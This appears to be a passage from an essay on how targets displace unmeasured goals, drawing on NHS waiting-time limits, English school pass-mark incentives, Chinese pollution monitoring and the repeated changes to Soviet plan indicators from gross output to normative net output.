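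The target shifted some delay from one group of patients to another within the department. When many patients were close to four hours, doctors turned to those about to breach the limit, so newly arrived patients with complicated conditions waited longer. Those with simple conditions did not. The mortality estimate covers many of the patients who waited longer as well as those who were seen sooner, so the shift seems to have saved lives on balance.

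The estimated 14% fall in deaths within 30 days of attending A&E applies only to patients whose stays the limit affected. The Institute for Government overstates the result by presenting it without that restriction.

### Harm that these studies could not see

None of these studies could have detected what happened in Bristol. Losing sight while waiting for a glaucoma check does not count as a death and may never lead to an inpatient readmission. Even if all 25 patients had died, their deaths would have been too few to notice in the national A&E data, where about 2% of patients died within 30 days, or roughly half a million deaths over 24.7 million visits.

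Gruber and colleagues also followed only people who came to A&E. If a hospital cancelled someone's hip operation to free a bed, their results leave out that patient's pain and delay. Their method holds staffing, computer systems and budgets constant, so it can measure only what the four-hour incentive did in a department already organized around it, not what other services lost when hospitals first moved nurses and money into A&E.

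The unmeasured duties may have suffered less than usual because the budget was growing. The Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* notes that large increases in NHS funding made rapid improvement easier. The recommender system was in a similar position while it had spare attention. The results from those years are therefore a weak guide to the effects the same targets would have under a fixed budget.

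Bevan later answered no to the question in the title of his paper *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009). This is consistent with the gaming he had documented, because a target can cause real harm in some places and still do more good than harm overall.

### Untested subjects and pupils far from the pass mark

Teachers divide a fixed school week, so time for one subject has to come from another. Public Finance's *Targetitis is damaging public sector, MPs told* (2002) reports that David Hart, who led the National Association of Head Teachers, told MPs that England's literacy and numeracy targets had crowded out sport and drama. His members had an interest in weaker targets, but his complaint is what we would expect from the timetable problem in the section on linear programs.

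Judson's comparison of American states, described earlier, is consistent with this. Schools in states whose ratings counted science spent about as much time on reading and mathematics as schools in other states, so any extra time for science presumably came from subjects that no state rating covered, such as art or music. Judson did not measure the time spent on those subjects.

A rating based on the share of pupils who pass also gives a school a reason to favour some pupils over others. Suppose a teacher has eight spare hours, the pass mark is 50, and each hour of help raises one pupil's score by a point. The teacher can get two more pupils to pass by spending two hours on one with 48 and six on one with 44. A pupil with 20 would need 30 hours, and a pupil with 80 has already passed, so helping either adds nothing to the rating. The tests cover every pupil, but the rating omits the progress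 of those far from the pass mark.

How far teachers act on this incentive depends on how much they care about the other pupils. A rating based on average improvement would remove this incentive, because an hour of teaching would count equally whichever pupil received it. The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh rewarded improvement, so they were closer to such a rating than to a pass mark.

The ambulance target worked like a pass mark too. A trust had to reach 75% of urgent calls within eight minutes, so serving a remote village that no crew could reach in time did nothing for its rating. Ministers also faced a pass mark. Wright recalled one who resigned because schools had narrowly missed the exact literacy and numeracy figures, although Wright thought the schools had substantially met the targets.

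Removing measurement also has drawbacks. The Institute for Government points out that pupils in Wales fell behind those in England after the Welsh government abolished school league tables. If the comparison rests on exam results, it shows that the tables had raised those results, but not what happened to sport and drama.

### Officials with several targets at once

An official who is responsible for several goals will look for actions that satisfy all of them. Local leaders in China, whose promotion depended partly on the river readings discussed in the previous section, also had to deliver economic growth. Cleaning up a factory reduces output whether it is upstream or downstream of a monitoring station, but only an upstream cleanup improves the reading that superiors see.

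The gap that He, Wang and Zhang found between firms on either side of a station fits this account. The water target protected the stretches of river where a station could detect pollution, but the growth target still gave officials a reason to neglect the rest.

### Adding indicators and cutting them again

When a target harms something it leaves out, people often ask for another target. A sexual health clinic in Bristol told MPs on the Health Committee that it was turning away 500 people a week. The committee recommended that such patients get treatment within 48 hours, and the government agreed. But a 48-hour limit can displace care too. When family doctors had a 48-hour limit for appointments, many local health bodies would not book any further ahead than that. A voter complained about this to Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign.

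The national list of headline targets became shorter. Public Finance reported that the Treasury and other departments agreed 366 in 1998, and that there were 123 by 2002. The National Audit Office's *Measuring the performance of government departments* counted about 160 in 2001.

Fewer targets can cover just as much if they concern outcomes, because one outcome can depend on many activities. More than two thirds of the 160 targets concerned outcomes, such as better health. But officials still have to choose an indicator for each outcome. Andrew Turnbull, the head of the civil service, gave the example of a target to increase the number of farmland birds. The aim was better care of the countryside, but the easiest way to meet the target would be to breed birds in cages and release them.

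A shorter national list did not mean fewer targets for a hospital, either. Wright thought the number of targets that departments imposed on local services was still growing. His committee wanted the government to keep only the minimum needed to guarantee key national entitlements, but another member, Brian White, said that when only a few targets remain, every interest group left out asks for one of its own.

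Many repairs concerned the quality of the indicators rather than their number. Even so, auditors judged one target in ten unfit for purpose in 2007, according to the House of Commons Library's *Targets as a policy tool* (2010). By the 2010 election all the main parties were promising to limit targets, and the Conservatives said they would scrap hundreds that dictated how services should work. None of the larger parties proposed abolishing targets altogether. In November 2010 the government lowered the share of patients who had to leave A&E within four hours from 98% to 95%.

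Bevan and Hood did not think a longer list would solve the problem. They proposed keeping some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when, just as Ederer and colleagues' coin toss keeps some uncertainty about pay. They also wanted independent audits of the data and more in-person visits, since staff often tell visitors about problems that no indicator covers.

The omission that caused the trouble in Bristol has been only partly fixed. Eye services now have a performance standard for follow-up appointments, and health officials have asked hospitals for data on delays. But England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, says few hospitals submit any, and expects that making submission compulsory would help. In July 2025 an MP complained that waiting-list figures still counted only first appointments (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

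The Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2025) told MPs that the waiting list for eye care in England rose by 81% in ten years, to 593,646 in August 2025. Failed or delayed treatment and failures to arrange follow-up were the most common causes of negligence claims. Westminster Brief's *Glaucoma Care England* reports that in January 2026 another MP described a patient who had a prompt first appointment and a diagnosis of glaucoma. The hospital postponed the follow-up, and the patient then missed an appointment. A year later, the patient had lost much of their field of vision.

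National policy has even treated follow-ups as something to reduce. A plan to shorten waiting lists aimed to cut follow-ups by 25% to free appointments for new patients, but it cut them by only 0.1%, according to Care England's *Reducing NHS waiting times for elective care* (2025). Many follow-ups may be unnecessary, so a careful reduction could help everyone. But a hospital gets the same credit under a target for the total whether it drops a routine check or one that would have caught worsening glaucoma.

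## Soviet planning and the growth of plan indicators

The Soviet Union set production targets for its factories for more than sixty years and repeatedly changed what those targets measured. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the national plan, and the ministry in charge of each industry divided its share among *enterprises*, such as factories and mines. Kushnirsky, who worked at a research institute under Gosplan for almost 14 years before emigrating, describes five main kinds of target in *Soviet Planning* (1982), for production, investment, labour, finance and supplies.

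Until 1965 the main indicator was *gross output*, the money value of everything an enterprise produced, including unfinished goods. Managers earned bonuses for reaching the target. Hungary copied this system. The economist János Kornai studied it in Hungarian light industry and reported in *Over-centralization of economic management* (1957) that ministry departments prepared each enterprise's yearly plan and that its manager had almost no share in the work. Kemp (1960), reviewing the study, explains that top managers' bonuses depended on quarterly plans set in money. Factories therefore favored expensive articles to increase the total, and rushed at the end of each quarter to get past 100%.

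Planners tended to raise the next target after a good result, so managers had less reason to go far beyond 100% of the plan. A Soviet manager was therefore often more like the earlier example of an agent with a target than the agent that never stops. As a result, protecting one attribute could push another down.

The targets all drew on the same workers, materials and managers' time. An enterprise could not simply buy more materials when it ran short, because the state rationed them. According to Kushnirsky, planners learned from experience that when bonuses came to depend more on one indicator, performance on the others got worse. This is what the multitask model predicts when tasks compete for effort.

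### Nails, clothing, electricity and ploughing

In a famous story, a Soviet factory with a target set in tonnes makes a single giant nail. The story comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a state-approved satirical magazine. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and an official replies that it doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its plan. The cartoon exaggerates a real problem. Targets in tonnes encouraged factories to make heavy products, and targets in tonne-kilometres encouraged transport organizations to carry heavy goods over long distances.

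Clothing is a better-documented case. When plans measured gross output, a factory got credit for a coat whether or not it sold. In early 1964, Soviet shops held more than 500 million roubles' worth of ready-made clothing that they could not sell, according to Soviet trade journal figures quoted by Germain. In 1965 the government replaced gross output with sales revenue, which counted only goods that a purchaser had accepted. A Soviet account in *Liberman Reforms*, on Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, described this as putting production under the economic control of purchasers.

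However, the factory sold to the state trading network, not to the people who would wear its clothes. The new indicator would have counted the unsold clothing of 1964 as sold, because it was already in the shops. Kushnirsky describes the same problem after the reform, when shops received unwanted goods through the supply system and some of the goods lay on the shelves for years. The original harm had continued under a new indicator, so this was not displacement.

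The sales target encouraged waste of electricity. Power producers about to miss their annual target tried to sell other enterprises as much energy as possible before the year ended. The government dropped sales revenue as a target for electricity and gas in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis.

Planners also tried to reduce waste by setting norms for how much material or energy an enterprise should use per unit of output. Gosplan required a reduction from the previous year's actual use of materials. An enterprise that saved everything it could in one year would have struggled to meet the next year's norm, so enterprises kept their norms high enough to allow easy cuts later.

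Soviet tractor drivers were often paid by the area they ploughed and did not answer for the harvest, so they could earn well by ploughing quickly and badly. The remedy was the brigade method, which made a team responsible for the harvest. The harvest depends on the depth, timing and care of the ploughing, so basing pay on it can protect all three without a separate indicator for each. But it also depends on the weather, which makes the team's pay riskier.

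### What the 1965 reform removed

The prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, presented the reform as a cut in the number of orders from above. Kosygin (1965), in *On Improving Industrial Management*, proposed that an enterprise should have set targets for

- the volume of goods sold;
- the main assortment of goods;
- the wage fund, or total wage bill;
- total profit and profitability; and
- payments to the state budget and allocations from it.

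Accounts of the reform differ on how many indicators remained. The encyclopedia article *Kosygin Reforms* lists seven, while Bibliotekar.ru gives a reduction from 30 to 9. The difference may come partly from what counts as an indicator. Kosygin's list has seven if profit and profitability are counted separately, and payments and allocations are too. He also kept targets for centralized investment, new technology and supplies.

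Kushnirsky puts the number of products with centrally planned quantities at about 4,000 for 1963–64, about 2,700 for 1968–70 and about 4,000 again for 1981. As with the British targets, a shorter list of headline indicators did not necessarily mean less detailed control.

The labour targets show why indicators came back. Before the reform, an enterprise had four: productivity, number of employees, average wages and the wage fund. Kosygin kept only the wage fund for the time being, because total wages had to stay in balance with the supply of consumer goods, or people would have money and nothing to spend it on.

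With only total wages fixed, an enterprise could employ fewer people and pay each of them more. Some did, but party authorities opposed layoffs, and planners brought average wages under strict control. Enterprises then had little reason to aim for higher productivity, so in 1973 it became a compulsory target again. Since productivity was output per employee, an enterprise could meet this target while hiring more people, as long as output grew faster than staff. The government therefore limited the number of employees at enterprises in Moscow and Leningrad, where it wanted to restrict settlement. In 1979 it extended staff limits to enterprises generally. By then, planners again controlled total wages, average wages, productivity and staff numbers in some form.

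### Costs, quality and deliveries

The reform also removed the compulsory target for production costs. Kosygin argued that a profit target would make costs more important. Early results gave this some support. At the Kosino knitwear factory, lower costs accounted for most of the increase in profit during the first nine months of 1966, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Problems of Raising Efficiency*. However, the article notes that generalized data on the new system did not yet exist, so it relied on individual factories.

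Within a few years, costs were rising rapidly. An enterprise could increase its sales revenue, and with it its bonus fund, by using more expensive materials and parts made elsewhere. Machine-building plants benefited especially, since they could exceed their sales targets in money while making fewer machines than planned. Rising prices also made these targets easier to meet, because planners hoped to hold prices down and so assumed smaller increases than they expected. Between 1975 and 1980, the average price of machine tools rose by 42.5% and that of trucks by 43.7%.

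Kushnirsky read several memos in which Gosplan specialists recommended restoring the cost target. The government decided against this, partly because new and better products often cost more to make. It had declared the 1971–75 five-year plan a "period of quality" and expected a cost target to discourage the improvements it wanted. Planners instead tightened the norms for materials and energy, and allowed looser norms for new processes. Quality did not improve dramatically, and from 1976 plans also set the share of products that had to be of high quality.

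Another repair concerned broken contracts. An enterprise could make too much of a convenient product and too little of an awkward one, yet still reach its total. Under a method developed in 1976–77, extra deliveries of one product no longer made up for missing deliveries of another when planners calculated the bonus fund. If planned sales are *Q* and undelivered orders are worth *U*, the enterprise gets credit for

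*Q* − *U*.

Suppose an enterprise plans to sell 100 roubles' worth of goods, fails to deliver 10 and sells 15 extra elsewhere. It has sold 105 roubles' worth but is credited with only 90. Planners used the method to cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles in 1979, but this had little effect on deliveries. Plans changed so often that it was hard to tell which enterprises had really broken their contracts. The penalties also did little about the material shortages that could cause missed deliveries.

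### The move to normative net output in 1979

Sales revenue counts the value of materials as if the enterprise had produced it. In 1979 the government replaced sales revenue as the main basis for bonuses, and began to measure labour productivity with *normative net output*, which leaves materials out. Many enterprises could not easily calculate their actual net output for each product, so planners assigned every product a fixed norm:

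N = W(1 + K) + π.

W is the wages of the workers who make the product, K is the ratio of managers' and other staff's pay to those wages, and π is a standard profit calculated on costs other than materials. According to a Soviet text translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Economic Affairs*, the indicator was meant to save materials and labour and to improve the quality of enterprises' work.

The following example compares three coats, with all amounts in roubles. K is 0.2, the standard profit is 25% of costs other than materials, and the price is the cost of materials plus the norm.

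| Coat | Materials | Production wages | Price | Normative net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Fur-trimmed | 90 | 10 | 105 | 15 |
| Embroidered | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 |

A factory with a sales target does better making fur-trimmed coats than plain ones, because they take the same labour but earn 60 roubles more. If the target is normative net output instead, the fur adds nothing, but an embroidered coat counts for twice as much as a plain one and uses no more material.

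Whether this leads to too much embroidery depends on which resource is scarce. If the factory has no spare labour, making one embroidered coat means giving up two plain ones, and the score stays the same. If it has idle workers but too little cloth, switching to embroidered coats doubles the score. Soviet enterprises often faced something like the second situation, because the authorities rationed materials and discouraged layoffs.

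In 1981, Kushnirsky predicted that the new indicator would favour labour-intensive products, even with staff limits in place. It was then too soon to know how strong the effect would be.

Under the new rules, bonuses officially depended mainly on productivity and the share of high-quality products, but Kushnirsky counts five influences in practice: net output, the number of employees, quality, profit and deliveries. Some industries had others as well. An enterprise could therefore make up for a failure on one indicator with a success on another.

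### How much of this incomplete lists explain

Hewett (1984) writes that new reforms had become routine, arriving every five or six years, and repeats Gertrude Schroeder's phrase for them, "treadmill of reforms". Kushnirsky gives a similar account from inside the planning system. The faults of a new indicator became apparent, specialists wrote memos, and a few years later planners introduced another indicator with faults of its own. He blames this partly on the planners' limited authority, which let them change indicators but not the principles of the economy.

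He doubts that a better list would have been enough, and the investment record supports his view. The 1965 reform did not change the main investment targets, which already covered the completion of new capacity as well as spending. Yet in 1970 the country had about 35,000 construction projects under way, roughly three times as many as it could build on schedule. Between 1975 and 1979, unfinished investment grew by 29.9 billion roubles, while the whole fund from which investment came grew by only 12.5 billion. Kushnirsky attributes this to the absence of risk, since those who asked for a new project did not bear the loss if it took too long or turned out to be useless.

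Shortages weakened even well-chosen indicators. A sales target protects quality only if buyers can refuse bad goods, and Soviet purchasers rarely wanted to offend a supplier whose next delivery they needed to fulfil their own plans. In an economy with several competing suppliers, a producer of the same bad goods might have missed its sales target.

Bargaining also made targets less reliable. From 1967, ministries could change the quantities in an enterprise's plan during the year if Gosplan agreed. An enterprise in difficulty could therefore try to get an easier plan instead of producing more. Such changes make plan fulfilment a poor measure of performance, because it can rise when a ministry lowers the target, even if output does not.

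As in British hospitals, false reporting is different from displacement. Kushnirsky says that managers understated their stocks of unfinished goods when planning and overstated them when reporting results, which made gross output seem to grow more than it had. But enterprises could also reach their targets without lying. The CIA pointed out that official growth figures made centrally planned economies appear to fulfil their plans, although the output of individual products was too low for that. Double counting and a shift to more expensive goods could produce such a gap even if every report were accurate.

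Interviews with former managers and officials, including those the economist Joseph Berliner conducted with emigrants in the 1950s, are good evidence of why people evaded targets. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happened, because emigrants may not be typical and may remember the most absurd cases best.

The Soviet press published many examples while the planning system was still operating, but the party decided what the press could discuss. Kushnirsky took newspaper criticism of the supply system as a sign that the Central Committee had approved the criticism. The debate ended in the early 1970s, though shortages continued. A count of published complaints would therefore partly measure what the party wanted to change.

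Archives can show how a target changed during the year and what officials said privately about it. They are the best source on decisions that rested on internal memos, such as the refusal to restore the cost target. But ministries' files contain many of the figures that enterprises had reason to distort, and they are unlikely to reveal much about an attribute that nobody recorded.

In a more radical change than a new list of targets, Hungary gave state enterprises more independence from 1968 and exposed them to market signals. The reform drew on ideas in Kornai's *Overcentralization in economic administration* (1994), first published in English in 1959. Dabrowski describes the results as mixed. Hungary also changed prices and managers' powers at the same time, so its experience cannot isolate the effect of relying less on targets. The mixed results are therefore only weak evidence that incomplete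 lists of targets were not the main problem.
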